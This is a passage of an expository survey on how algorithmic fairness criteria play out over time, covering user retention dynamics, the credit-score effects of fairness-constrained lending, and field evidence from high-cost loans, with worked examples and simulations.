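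The researchers then trained classifiers on the Adult dataset, a standard set of records for predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They formed pairs of groups by sex, race and nationality, and tracked representation under a common threshold, equalised false positive or false negative costs, and equalised loss. The dataset doesn't record anyone joining or leaving a service, so they imposed the retention equation, in which arrivals were equal and error drove departures. The test shows how the model behaves with real differences between groups' records, but provides no evidence that people would leave at the assumed rates.

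### Deriving a criterion from the dynamics

Equalised loss matches the reason people leave if that reason is errors alone, but not if they leave because they are rejected. Suppose both groups have a 20% error rate, but the service approves 50% of group a and 30% of group b, and each group's retention rate equals its approval rate. With 1,000 arrivals per group each round, group a levels off at 2,000 users and group b at 1,429. Demographic parity would have kept the groups the same size by equalising their approval rates.

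Zhang and colleagues propose a general method for choosing a criterion when several factors matter:

1. Write next round's number of users in each group as a function of the current number, the arrivals and every factor that affects coming or going.
2. For each possible pair of thresholds, find a stable fixed point, if there is one.
3. Keep the pairs for which the ratio between the groups at the fixed point is as close as possible to the ratio of their arrivals.

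The remaining pairs make up the criterion. Exact equality may be impractical, so the researchers also define a wider set of pairs within a chosen tolerance of it.

One of their examples is a loan market where approvals keep applicants in the system and errors discourage newcomers. (Their formula has retention fall as approvals rise, which contradicts their explanation and is probably a slip.) Following the explanation, let retention equal the approval rate and multiply arrivals by one minus the error rate. A group then settles at

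β × (1 − error rate)/(1 − approval rate)

Suppose each group has 1,000 potential newcomers per round. A lender that approves 50% of group a with a 20% error rate will have 1,000 × 0.8/0.5 = 1,600 users from that group in the long run. If its error rate in group b is 36%, it needs to approve 60% of that group to have the same number of users, since 1,000 × 0.64/0.4 = 1,600. Equalising the long-run number of users in this example therefore requires different approval rates and leaves the error rates unequal.

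This lender could fail an early audit in two ways. Its approval rates and error rates differ between groups in every round, so it would never pass a check on either. Its representation also worsens at first. If each group starts with 1,000 users, the next round has 1,300 from group a and 1,240 from group b, so group b's share falls to 48.8% before returning to 50%. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a dynamic of this type, representation was also unequal at first in every run, even when the decisions were close to the ideal criterion, because the method is based only on the system's fixed points, not the path to them.

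A lender could misuse this argument to excuse a disparity that will never close. To accept it, an auditor would need both evidence of how applicants respond and a date by which the gap should have narrowed.

In one simulation, departures depended on false positives, and equal false positive rates preserved representation better than the other criteria did. In another, none of the four standard criteria could preserve representation when qualified people left in response to wrongful rejections and unqualified people left in response to wrongful acceptances. Leaving over a wrongful acceptance would be odd for a loan but makes sense for a medical test, where a false positive is unwelcome.

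Two groups can settle at different sizes even when a service makes both kinds of error equally often in each. Suppose the service wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people and wrongly accepts 40% of unqualified people in both groups, and users leave at those same rates, so each round 10% of qualified users and 40% of unqualified users leave. Each round, 1,000 people join each group, of whom 600 are qualified in group a and 400 in group b. Group a levels off at 6,000 qualified and 1,000 unqualified users, or 7,000 in total. Group b levels off at 4,000 qualified and 1,500 unqualified users, or 5,500 in total.

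### Equal error through worse service

Equalised loss has a serious drawback even when errors are the reason people leave, because a service can satisfy it by making more mistakes about the better-served group. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) points out that fairness methods can narrow a gap this way, and mentions minimum standards for each group's outcome as an alternative.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, this is more than a remote possibility. The decision-maker can only move thresholds. Without a fairness criterion, it would give each group the threshold that suits that group best, whatever the shares. No threshold can reduce the worse-served group's errors further, so the only way to equalise is to raise the other group's. With the error formulas from the earlier example, the results would be:

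| Rule | Error, group a | Error, group b | Users, group a | Users, group b | Group b's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | 8.3% | 33.1% | 12,015 | 3,020 | 20% |
| Best threshold for each group | 8% | 28% | 12,500 | 3,571 | 22% |
| Equalised loss | 28% | 28% | 3,571 | 3,571 | 50% |

Group b benefits when the service stops requiring equal approval rates, because its threshold no longer has to be a compromise. Equalising loss gives it no further benefit, and its share of users rises to 50% only because almost 9,000 users from group a leave.

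The comparison also shows that the fairness criterion creates the feedback loop in this model. With separate thresholds and no criterion, group a's growth doesn't affect decisions about group b. If a service has to use one model or one threshold for everyone, its groups affect each other with or without a formal criterion.

To help group b, the service needs to judge that group's members more accurately, for example by collecting more informative data. If it reduced group b's errors from 30% to 20% and left group a's at 10%, group b would level off at 5,000 users and group a at 10,000. Compared with 20% errors in both groups, group b would be just as well off and group a would have twice as many users. A rule that sets a maximum error rate for every group would allow this outcome, but equalised loss would not.

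A group's share of users can still matter as well as its headcount. If the service trains one model on all its users, as in the text-prediction case, a group with a small share has little influence on the next version. Users of a social or trading platform may also need enough people like themselves to make it worthwhile. These reasons do not apply to every service, so the case for equal error depends on what a group loses when the other is larger.

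People's views of fairness don't always favour equality either. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) reports that participants preferred models that treated groups identically when the groups' original performance was equal or unknown. When it differed, they judged a new model against each group's original performance. People who think this way might see a rise in group a's errors from 8% to 28% as a loss and leave in greater numbers than the error rate alone would predict. But the study measured opinions about models and did not track whether anyone stopped using one.

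### The choice of a target ratio

Zhang and colleagues treat representation as sustained if the ratio between the groups in the system matches the ratio between their arrivals. This assumes that the arrival ratio is fair. Suppose the two groups are equally large in the population, but a lender has a history of turning group b away, so 900 newcomers per round come from group a and only 100 from group b. If the error rate is 20% in both groups, their numbers settle at 4,500 and 500. The lender meets the target exactly, even though group b makes up only a tenth of its users.

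Raab, Boczar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies*, instead compare participation rates, meaning the fraction of each group's prospective users who choose to take part. If each group in the example has 10,000 prospective users, the participation rates are 45% and 5%, which makes the exclusion visible. The disadvantage is that someone has to decide who counts as a prospective user and estimate how many there are.

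Arrivals may also depend on earlier decisions. Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection With Positive Reinforcement*, study college admissions and hiring under the hypothesis that selecting slightly more applicants from an under-represented group will lead more of that group to apply in later rounds. If so, a policy that only preserves the current ratio of arrivals leaves in place an imbalance that selection could reduce. Zhang and colleagues' general equation allows decisions to affect arrivals, but their target ratio still comes from a fixed baseline.

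Most of these models include only one provider, so users who leave have nowhere else to go. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), groups can divide their members among several providers and shift towards those that make fewer mistakes about them. A group that is small on one service may then be well served by another. This is more likely to help users of video sites, who have several to choose from, than applicants to the only employment agency in a city.

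### What is known about departures

Choosing a criterion this way requires knowing why people leave, which few studies measure. Recommender systems provide some of the largest datasets. *Stay or Stray* (2026) models a service with a majority of users who like popular items and a minority with niche tastes. In the model, recommendations adapt quickly to each interaction, while the user population changes slowly. The study fitted the model to about 410 million user-item interactions from a commercial music platform, where niche users left disproportionately often. This is consistent with the study's theory, but niche users could also have left for reasons unrelated to the recommendations, such as a smaller catalogue in their genre.

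Even in recommendation, users may stay or leave for reasons other than accuracy. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which a group that receives less exposure becomes less active and then receives even less. The proposed response is to give that group more exposure than short-term engagement would justify. In such a system, a fairness criterion based on prediction error could miss what keeps people active.

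People may also stay because they have taken part before. *Fairness as an Investment* (2026) considers virtual power plants, which pay households to change their electricity use when the grid needs it. In data from iFlex, a Norwegian experiment, households that had responded more in the recent past cut their demand more during later events, although each additional past response had a smaller effect. If taking part builds a habit, an operator that always calls on the same households will gradually lose the others. But the pattern could also arise because some households are keener than others and respond well every time.

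*Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against a simple link between bad treatment and departure. It studies an online platform where drivers publish listings and collect reviews. Minority drivers faced a disparity that shrank as they built a reputation. To check whether this was because drivers had left, the researchers returned to the profiles in December 2018 and looked for new reviews. Minority drivers were more likely than others to have continued. New drivers were generally more likely to quit, but the researchers found no evidence that minority newcomers quit more often than other newcomers.

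A lack of new reviews is an imperfect sign that someone has left, and the study doesn't explain why minority drivers stayed. They may have had fewer alternatives. If so, equal retention would be poor evidence of fair treatment, because a group with nowhere else to go will tolerate worse service. A criterion designed only to preserve representation would not detect unequal treatment that doesn't make users leave.

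### Learning the response while the service runs

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a decision-maker will not always know the participation dynamics, and suggest estimating them from real-world measurements. Raab and colleagues criticise the 2019 method for needing the full dynamics in advance. Their alternative requires only local information, which a firm could collect with small experiments:

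1. The firm gives different users slightly different versions of its policy and estimates how small changes affect total loss and the disparity in participation.
2. It adjusts the policy by a small step that reduces total loss. If the disparity is above a chosen limit, the step also has to reduce the disparity by a minimum amount.
3. It repeats the process with the users who participate under the new policy.

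The disparity is the variance of the groups' participation rates. For example, rates of 80% and 60% are each 10 percentage points from their mean, so the variance is 0.01. Raab and colleagues proved that the process converges to a policy that satisfies the limit and that no small permitted change can improve. The proof requires small enough steps, accurate measurements and at least one policy that satisfies the limit.

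They compared this method with two others. One leaves out the population's response entirely, and the other includes it when calculating total loss but not disparity. Participation depends on how people react, so a method that treats the current users as fixed cannot identify which policy would make participation more equal.

The tests used records from the 2018 American Community Survey and a collection of film ratings. In one task, classifiers predicted income in Alabama. In another, they predicted whether a user had a stronger-than-usual preference for mystery over adventure films, with the aim of equal participation by gender. The researchers trained 100 classifiers for each task to find which combinations of group errors were possible, then assumed a curve that converted errors into participation. Their method satisfied the limit in every experiment, but the other two rarely did.

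That comparison overstates what is known about the alternatives. Raab and colleagues chose the starting points, response curves and limits to produce a variety of outcomes, so the failures are weak evidence of how often the simpler methods would fail in practice. As with the Adult dataset, the data combine real records with simulated departures.

Their measure can also rate worse service as fairer. Because it is based on variance, participation rates of 50% and 50% score better than 80% and 60%, although both groups participate more in the second case. The method tries to minimise total loss, which discourages needless harm, but it may still have to worsen one group's service to stay within the limit. One of their special cases assumes that the firm can worsen its service for any group at will.

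The approach also requires a firm to experiment on its users. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* lists it among several methods that depend on known dynamics or random exploration. A video site can easily vary its recommendations, but a lender that varies its approvals at random will give some people loans they can't repay. Raab and colleagues warn that noisy measurements can temporarily increase disparity, and that disparity may stay above the limit for many rounds before the process converges. In a test with three income groups, disparity was already above the limit at the start and rose partway through.

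## Credit scores after one round of fairness-constrained lending

Zhang and colleagues modelled how many people remain in a system. A loan can also change the credit scores of the people who remain. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how one round of lending changes a disadvantaged group's average score. They compared a bank that only maximises profit with banks that must also satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity. Either criterion can raise the group's average, leave it unchanged or lower it.

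### Two break-even points

Each person in the model has a score that determines p, the probability that they would repay a loan. As in Zhang and colleagues' model, the bank sets a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds might be open to legal challenge, but some fairness criteria are hard to meet without them.

The score-change function gives the expected effect of a loan on the borrower's score. In the researchers' simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150:

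expected change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is above 2/3. The bank has a break-even point of its own. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, its expected profit, counted in repaid loans, is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

which is positive only if p is above 4/5. Someone with a 75% chance of repaying would gain about 19 points on average, but the bank would lose a quarter of what it earns on a repaid loan. Lending to people between 2/3 and 4/5 therefore helps borrowers at the bank's cost. Below 2/3, the bank loses money and borrowers' scores fall on average.

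A bank that only maximises profit makes no loans to applicants whose probability of repayment is below 4/5, so its lending can't lower a group's average score. Liu and colleagues proved that scores can't fall under any such bank if it needs a higher repayment probability to break even than borrowers need to keep their expected scores from falling. They consider this assumption natural because a bank loses the whole amount on a default but earns only the interest on a repaid loan. The assumption would not hold for a lender that earned as much on a repaid loan as it lost on a default, which would break even at 1/2 and could profit from loans that lower scores.

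### The outcome curve

The outcome curve shows how a group's average score changes as the bank lends to more of its members, starting with the best scores. Suppose group b, the disadvantaged group, consists of five equal bands:

| Repayment probability in band | Score change per loan | Share of group b with loans, down to this band | Average change across group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
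| 70% | +7.5 | 40% | +12 |
| 50% | −37.5 | 60% | +4.5 |
| 30% | −82.5 | 80% | −12 |
| 10% | −127.5 | 100% | −37.5 |

The average in the last column includes people without loans, whose scores stay the same in the model. The curve rises while the next borrower's repayment probability is above 2/3, then falls.

A profit-maximising bank lends only to the top band, so group b's average rises by 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues use this result as the baseline for three regions:

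- **Relative improvement:** the average rises by more than it would under the profit-maximising bank. Here, this happens when the bank lends to between 20% and 44% of the group.
- **Relative harm:** the average rises by less than the baseline. This happens between 44% and about 65%, and also below 20%, where the bank turns down people who would benefit.
- **Active harm:** the average falls. This happens above about 65%.

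### When demographic parity does harm

Suppose the five bands in group a have repayment probabilities of 98%, 96%, 94%, 90% and 60%. A profit-maximising bank lends to 80% of group a and 20% of group b. Under demographic parity, the bank must approve the same share of each group, and it chooses the most profitable share. It can turn down profitable customers in group a, make unprofitable loans in group b, or do some of each.

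The bank's choice depends on the size of the groups. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 120 are from group b, and is considering raising the common approval rate from 60% to 80%. This would add 176 loans in group a, each with an expected profit of 0.5, and 24 loans in group b, each with an expected loss of 2.5. The bank would gain 88 and lose 60, so it would raise the rate. If 250 of the applicants were from group b, the same increase would gain 75 and lose 125, so the bank would stay at 60%.

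The same calculation for equal opportunity gives these results for group b:

| Group b's share of applicants | Demographic parity: approval rate | Demographic parity: average score change | Equal opportunity: approval rate | Equal opportunity: average score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | +12 | 40% | +12 |
| 25% | 60% | +4.5 | 42% | +11.3 |
| 12% | 80% | −12 | 60% | +4.5 |

Demographic parity helps group b when the groups are equally large and harms it when group b is a small minority. Liu and colleagues proved that this harm can occur whenever group b's average score would fall if the bank lent to it at the rate that a profit-maximising bank uses for group a. If group b is small enough, the bank loses less profit by lending too much to group b than by lending less to group a. An audit would find equal approval rates in all three rows, but the change in scores depends on how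 likely the additional borrowers are to repay.

### When equal opportunity avoids harm, and when it lends less

Equal opportunity does better in the last two rows because it compares only people who would repay. Half of group b would repay, and most of them are in the top bands, so the bank reaches 84% of them by lending to 60% of the group. Reaching the same share in group a requires lending to about 78% of that group. The criterion therefore allows a lower approval rate in group b, so fewer people there get loans they are unlikely to repay.

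Liu and colleagues analyzed two groups whose credit scores have the same distribution, except that group b's are lower by a fixed amount. They assumed that repayment probability rises linearly with the score, and that lending to everyone in group b who scores above the group's average would raise that average. Under these assumptions, they proved that demographic parity lowers group b's average and equal opportunity raises it for a range of group sizes. Whenever demographic parity raises the average in this setting, equal opportunity does too.

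This ranking doesn't hold in general. Equal opportunity can also cause active harm if group b is small enough, and in some settings it does harm while demographic parity helps.

Equal opportunity requires a bank to lend to the same share of people who would repay in each group. This can even lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any criterion. Suppose 40% of group b, the disadvantaged group, have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance. In group a, 60% have a 90% chance and the rest have a 70% chance. Without a criterion, a profit-maximising bank lends to the 40% of group b and the 60% of group a most likely to repay. Although a smaller share of group b gets loans, those loans reach 86% of its members who would repay, compared with 66% in group a.

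The bank can equalise these rates by lending to more people in group a, at a loss, or to fewer people in group b. If the groups are equally large, the second option is cheaper, so the bank cuts its approval rate in group b from 40% to about 30%. It turns down applicants with a 95% chance of repaying, and the group's average gain falls from 25.5 points to about 19. Liu and colleagues attribute this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity never lowers group b's approval rate, as long as the profit-maximising bank approves a smaller share of group b than of group a.

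### The simulation with 2003 credit scores

To see whether harm could occur with realistic score distributions, the researchers used 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850. The data included race labels, and the simulation covered two groups, black and white non-Hispanic people, who made up 18% and 82% of the population. A person counted as having defaulted if they were at least 90 days late on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers estimated repayment probabilities separately for each group because repayment rates at the same score differed between the groups.

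They ran the simulation with two kinds of bank:

| Loss on a default, relative to profit on a repaid loan | Bank's break-even probability | Effect of demographic parity on black borrowers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 80% | Falls |
| 10 times | 91% | Does not fall |

Neither equal opportunity nor profit maximisation lowered the average score in either case. With the 4:1 bank, they changed black borrowers' scores by similar amounts, so equal opportunity offered little extra benefit. Fairness criteria can help more when the bank is very cautious. The 10:1 bank rejects everyone whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 91%, although a loan would raise their scores on average.

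The scores and defaults are real, but the score changes of +75 for repayment and −150 for default are assumptions. A different ratio would move the harm threshold. If default removed 300 points, for example, borrowers would break even at an 80% repayment probability, the same as the 4:1 bank, so no loan that the bank expected to lose money on would raise their scores on average. The records also count defaults on any account, not just a new loan, so they show how often people with a given score defaulted but not how one more loan would have affected them.

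The model covers a single round. Liu and colleagues argue that institutions usually re-evaluate their systems after some time, and that over longer periods economic conditions may matter more than lending decisions. Later models repeat the round many times.

### Underestimated scores

The results so far assume that the bank knows everyone's true repayment probability. If it underestimates one group's probabilities, it lends too little to that group, and a fairness criterion that makes it lend more is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues proved that underestimating a group's scores lowers its approval rate under either profit maximisation or demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if an additional condition holds.

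In the five-band example, suppose each band in group b is really 10 percentage points more likely to repay than the bank believes. The bank's decisions stay the same because they depend on its estimates, but their effects change:

| Approval rate in group b | Average change if estimates are right | Average change if estimates are 10 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | +15 |
| 40% | +12 | +21 |
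| 60% | +4.5 | +18 |
| 80% | −12 | +6 |

When group b makes up 25% of applicants, demographic parity now raises the average score by 18 points, compared with 15 under profit maximisation. When group b makes up 12%, demographic parity no longer lowers the average, but it still does worse than profit maximisation.

This supports using fairness criteria wherever credit records are known to understate a group's ability to repay. If a bank instead overestimates that ability, the same criteria reach the harmful range sooner.

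### Optimising the outcome directly

If a bank or regulator knows the score-change function, it doesn't need a fairness criterion to predict which loans will help. Liu and colleagues propose maximising the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. The best policy is again a threshold. The bank lends until either the next loan would no longer raise the average or it reaches the limit on lost profit.

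In the five-band example, the best approval rate for group b is 40%. That is 20 more loans per 100 members than under profit maximisation, and the extra loans reduce the bank's profit by as much as it earns on 10 repaid loans. If the bank is willing to give up only half that amount, it lends to 30% of the group, and the group's average score rises by 11.25 points instead of 12. The policy for group b doesn't depend on group a, so a small minority no longer gets too many loans just because it is small.

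The gap between the groups can widen even when group b's average score rises. The profit-maximising bank raises group a's average by 50 points and group b's by 10.5, so the gap widens by about 40 points. The outcome-based policy still widens it by 38. Demographic parity with equally large groups would widen it by only 15 points, mainly because fewer people in group a would get loans.

The proposal also depends on an accurate outcome model, as the researchers acknowledge. A bank that assumed scores rise 75 points after repayment and fall 150 after default would lend to anyone with at least a 2/3 chance of repaying. If defaults actually lowered scores by more than that, loans to borrowers near the cutoff would harm them on average.

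### Rejected applicants in South Africa

Testing the score-change function requires knowing how a loan affects people on the margin of approval. Comparing borrowers with rejected applicants doesn't show this, because lenders reject people who already have worse prospects. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) avoided this problem by persuading a South African lender to reconsider some randomly chosen rejections.

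The lender offered small loans to working people at eight branches in and around Cape Town, Port Elizabeth and Durban. In autumn 2004, loan officers sorted new applications as usual but divided the rejections into hopeless cases and marginal ones. Software then randomly chose 325 of the 787 marginal applicants to display as "approve" and left the other 462 rejected. Applicants with better scores had a 50% chance of being chosen, and the others had a 25% chance. Branch staff made the final decision, lending to 53% of the applicants marked "approve" and 2% of those left rejected. Nearly all the loans ran for four months at an annual rate of 200%, and the median loan was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's monthly income.

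Credit records from about a year later show that people whom the software had approved were 7.6 percentage points more likely than the others to have a credit score. After about two years, the difference was 6.7 percentage points. Among people with a score, the loans had no detectable effect on it. The data rule out an average fall in score of more than about 11 points across everyone assigned a second look. Only about half of them borrowed, so the limit for borrowers is roughly twice as large.

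This evidence suggests that the loans changed credit scores by close to zero, but separately benefited people who previously had too little credit history for a score. Because the loans also affected who had a score, the comparison of scores is not fully random. If the newly scored people had unusually low scores, their inclusion could hide a small gain among the rest.

The trial is also a real case of a lender that was too cautious. Senior managers suspected that branch staff were rejecting too many people, and the extra loans appear to have made money, although much less than ordinary loans did. In the model's terms, some rejected applicants were above the bank's break-even point.

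High interest rates can also undermine the assumption that lenders are more cautious than is best for borrowers. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand from this lender repaid 1,470. If defaulters repaid nothing and there were no other costs, the lender would break even at a repayment probability of 68%, almost the same as the 2/3 in Liu and colleagues' simulation. If defaulters paid one of the four instalments before defaulting, it would break even at 57%. The lender could then profit from loans that, by the simulation's figures, lower borrowers' scores.

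### High-cost credit in the United Kingdom

Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2019), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, found more harm in British data. The loans they studied averaged £260 for 17 days, at annual rates of around 500%. Their data covered about 99% of the payday loans issued in the country in 2012 and 2013. For the largest lenders, they also had rejected applications and the credit-score cut-offs that determined many decisions. They compared first-time applicants just above a cut-off with those just below it, who were nearly identical but less likely to get a loan.

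Getting a loan lowered the borrower's credit score by 25.7 points, measured from January 2011 to January 2014. Six to twelve months after the loan, borrowers were 31 percentage points more likely to miss a payment on some other debt and 13 percentage points more likely to exceed their overdraft limit. Gathergood and colleagues caution that British credit bureau scores carry limited information because lenders there mostly calculate their own. However, the increase in missed payments doesn't depend on any score, and it also suggests that the loans made borrowers less creditworthy.

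The researchers also estimated how the effect varied with the applicant's initial score. A loan was associated with a fall of about 58 points in the lowest decile of applicants, a fall of 2 points in the seventh, and a rise of about 9 points in the ninth. This pattern resembles the score-change function, which is negative for risky borrowers and positive for safe ones. The evidence is weaker than the comparison at the cut-offs, because people with good scores who apply for payday loans may be unusual. It also gives a smaller effect than that comparison, a fall of only about 7 points in the decile that contains the cut-off.

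*High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2017) found a different pattern at another British lender, a chain of shops that typically lent £200 for six months at an average annual rate above 700%. The study covered 51,355 first-time applicants. The chain assigned them to loan officers at random, and some officers were more lenient than others. By comparing applicants assigned to lenient and strict officers, the researchers estimated that a loan lowered the average applicant's score by 4.7% within the same quarter, or about 25 points from an average initial score of 539.

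Scores fell too early for missed payments to be the cause. *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (2020), a later version of the study, concludes that the loans reduced borrowers' scores and later bank credit without affecting their repayment of debts. (The 2017 draft had reported more defaults.) Lenders apparently treat the loan itself as a sign of financial trouble. This fits the finding that getting a loan made no difference to the scores of applicants near the lender's minimum, who already looked risky.

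If this is right, the score-change function has the wrong form for high-cost credit. It assumes that a repaid loan raises the score and that safer borrowers gain more. But here, a loan could lower the score even if the borrower repaid, and people with better records could lose more. The outcome curve's hump shape depends on the assumption that a loan's effect improves with the borrower's score. If the average effect is negative even for good borrowers, the curve falls from the start, and any criterion that increases this kind of lending lowers the group's average score.

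The two British studies disagree about applicants near a cut-off. One found a large fall and the other found none. Gathergood and colleagues point out that the other study covered a single lender with about 2.3% of the market and could not show whether rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere. If many did, the comparison would understate the harm. The lender's loans were also longer than usual and came from shops, not websites. The near-complete market data are therefore the better guide to how typical payday loans affected marginal applicants at the time. Britain capped the cost of these loans in January 2015, so the effects may have changed since.

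Reporting rules can also determine whether a loan raises or lowers a borrower's credit score. Liberman and colleagues note that payday lenders in the United States do not report to the main credit bureaus, which would explain why an earlier American study found no effect on scores. Repaying an unreported loan can't raise the borrower's score either.

Even with ordinary mortgages, the change in borrowers' credit scores depends on when it is measured. Freddie Mac (2022), a US mortgage company, found that first-time buyers' scores fall on average after the purchase and then rise. One reason for the initial fall is the credit checks made during the mortgage application. The figures have no comparison group, so they don't show what the mortgage caused, but an evaluation soon after the purchase could find a fall in scores while one several years later could find a rise.

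These studies test what a loan does to a marginal borrower, and most of them concern credit far more expensive than an ordinary bank loan. None of them imposed a fairness criterion or compared its effects on two groups. Their estimates for marginal applicants range from a clear fall in credit scores to no change, so likely repayers may not gain as much as the simulation assumes.

### What a credit score leaves out

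A score predicts repayment and doesn't measure how well someone is living. Karlan and Zinman could compare the two, because a survey firm interviewed 626 of the 787 applicants or members of their households six to twelve months after the application. Compared with the applicants who stayed rejected, those whom the software had approved were:

- 11 percentage points more likely to have a job
- 5.8 points less likely to report hunger in the household in the past month
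- 7.4 points more likely to have a household income above the poverty line, although this result was only marginally significant.

The loans probably produced the first result by helping people get to work, for instance by paying for transport or car repairs. The effect was smaller on a separate question, with approved applicants 2.8 percentage points less likely to have left a job since applying. However, their mental health appeared worse, with signs of more stress. An index of all the outcomes rose by 0.07 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant gain. As with the credit scores, the effects on people who borrowed would be roughly twice as large.

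These gains came with no change in credit scores. Among applicants with a score, higher scores were weakly correlated with lower well-being on the index (−0.10). Having a score at all was weakly correlated with higher well-being (0.12).

Other marginal loans have had less clear benefits. Karlan and Zinman's second trial, reported in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (2009), was with a lender to small businesses in Manila. They described the effects as "diffuse, heterogeneous, and surprising". They found some evidence of higher profits, but apparently because businesses had shed unproductive workers. Those job losses would not appear in the borrowers' credit records.

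In the first months after taking out the loans, the British payday borrowers were less likely to exceed their overdraft limits, but later they became more likely to. Gathergood and colleagues accept that someone with an urgent need could be better off overall despite the later damage. A change in credit score over three years can't show whether the borrower spent the money on an emergency or an impulse purchase.

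Credit scores also don't capture some of the harm of rejection. In their basic model, Liu and colleagues assume that people without loans stay as they were on average, and they show how to add an effect of rejection if this assumption is false. It probably was false in South Africa, where every applicant had a verified job at the start and those who stayed rejected were less likely to have one months later. A lender trying to maximise credit scores would have had little reason to make those loans.

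## Lending policies compared after the population has changed

Liu and colleagues studied a single round of lending, but a bank keeps using its policy after its loans have changed people's scores. The policy that looked best on past data may therefore do worse than the alternatives on the population that results. Researchers study this mostly by simulation, since a test on real borrowers would require deploying policies they expect to do harm.

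### A hundred rounds of lending

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a simulation in which Google researchers ran the lending model for 100 steps. Of the two groups, group b starts with lower credit scores on average. Borrowers can apply again after a loan has changed their score. The bank learns its thresholds from the outcomes of its past loans. The researchers compared a bank that only maximises profit with one that must also satisfy equal opportunity.

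The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower threshold for group b than the profit-maximising bank did, and lent too much. Group b's scores fell more than group a's, and the gap between the groups ended up wider than under the profit-maximising bank. In the one-round simulation with 2003 credit scores, the two kinds of bank had changed black borrowers' scores by similar amounts. The results may differ because small effects build up over 100 steps, but the simulations also differ in how the bank sets its thresholds.

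However, group b received significantly more loans from the equal-opportunity bank. Srinivasan points out that this bank was better for group b if welfare is measured by loans, and worse if it is measured by credit scores.

The researchers also found that equal true positive rates at every step did not produce equal rates over the whole period. Suppose a bank approves 90% of the people who would repay in the first year and 50% in the second, with no difference between the groups:

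| | Group a: would repay | Group a: of these, approved | Group b: would repay | Group b: of these, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 300 | 270 | 100 | 90 |
| Year 2 | 100 | 50 | 300 | 150 |
| Both years | 400 | 320 (80%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |

An auditor finds no gap when checking each year separately but a gap of 20 percentage points when pooling the two years, because most of group b's good applicants applied in the year when the bank was strict. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

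Later studies therefore track several measures. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) reuses the lending model and reports the distance between the groups' score distributions, the total number of loans to each group and the true positive rate over the whole run.

### When the fairer policy later costs the lender less

In the Google simulation, enforcing fairness lowered group b's scores. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo instead looked for cases where giving fairness more weight eventually benefits both the lender and applicants.

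Their lender gives fairness a weight λ between 0 and 1 and chooses a threshold for each group that minimises

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

on past data. Different weights produce a menu of policies. On past data, no policy on the menu beats another on both counts, because a lower loss always comes with more unfairness. The lender and the applicants agree on one policy, the lender deploys it, and people's scores change. The same policy then faces the new population. A higher weight "dominates" a lower one if, with each judged on the population it has produced, it has no more loss and no more unfairness, and less of at least one.

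Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 83%. Group b has 400 members, of whom 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 100 have an 80% chance and 200 have a 30% chance. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next one by 10 percentage points, defaulting lowers it by 20, and rejection leaves it unchanged. A strict policy accepts people above the break-even point, and an inclusive policy accepts anyone with at least an 80% chance:

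| | Strict policy | Inclusive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, first round | 40 | 20 |
| Profit, second round | 90 | 122 |
| Group b's approval rate, first round | 25% | 50% |
| Group b's approval rate, second round | 22.5% | 42.5% |

On the first round's data, the inclusive policy doubles the approval rate but halves the lender's profit from group b. In the second round, it produces both a higher approval rate and more profit from that group than the alternative.

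Valdrighi and colleagues express dominance as a pair of inequalities, one for the lender's loss and one for unfairness. The inequality for loss holds if the change in the population favours the fairer policy by at least as much as that policy cost at the start. Here, profit rises by 50 between rounds under the strict policy and by 102 under the inclusive one. The difference of 52 more than covers the initial cost of 20. This is only a rearrangement of the definition, so it can't predict when dominance will occur. For that, the researchers give an argument in three steps:

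1. A higher weight on fairness lowers the threshold for the disadvantaged group, so the lender accepts people just below its break-even point.
2. Those people become cheaper for the lender on average. The ones who repay turn into profitable customers. The ones who default mostly fall below the threshold, and the lender can turn them down next time.
3. Those people do not face more rejections than before. The strict policy would have rejected them in both rounds, whereas the new one accepts them once and accepts those who repay again.

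The second step works because the lender shares in the borrowers' improvement but can walk away from those who get worse. For a lender that counts only the loans it makes, the expected later gain from accepting someone exactly at the break-even point is

loss on a default × (chance of repaying after one repaid loan − break-even chance)

If repaying raises that person's chance from 83% to 90%, the gain is 5 × 0.067, or about 0.33. The gain is positive whenever repayment raises the score. Under these conditions, Valdrighi and colleagues proved that some fairer policy dominates every policy whose weight on fairness is zero or sufficiently small.

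Their comparison counts only the second round. In the example, the inclusive policy is also ahead over both rounds, by 142 to 130. This doesn't hold for every cut in the threshold, but it does for a small enough one, because the initial loss shrinks faster than the later gain as the cut gets smaller. Halving the distance below the break-even point roughly halves the number of extra borrowers and halves the average loss on each.

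### Raising the worst-off group or closing the gap

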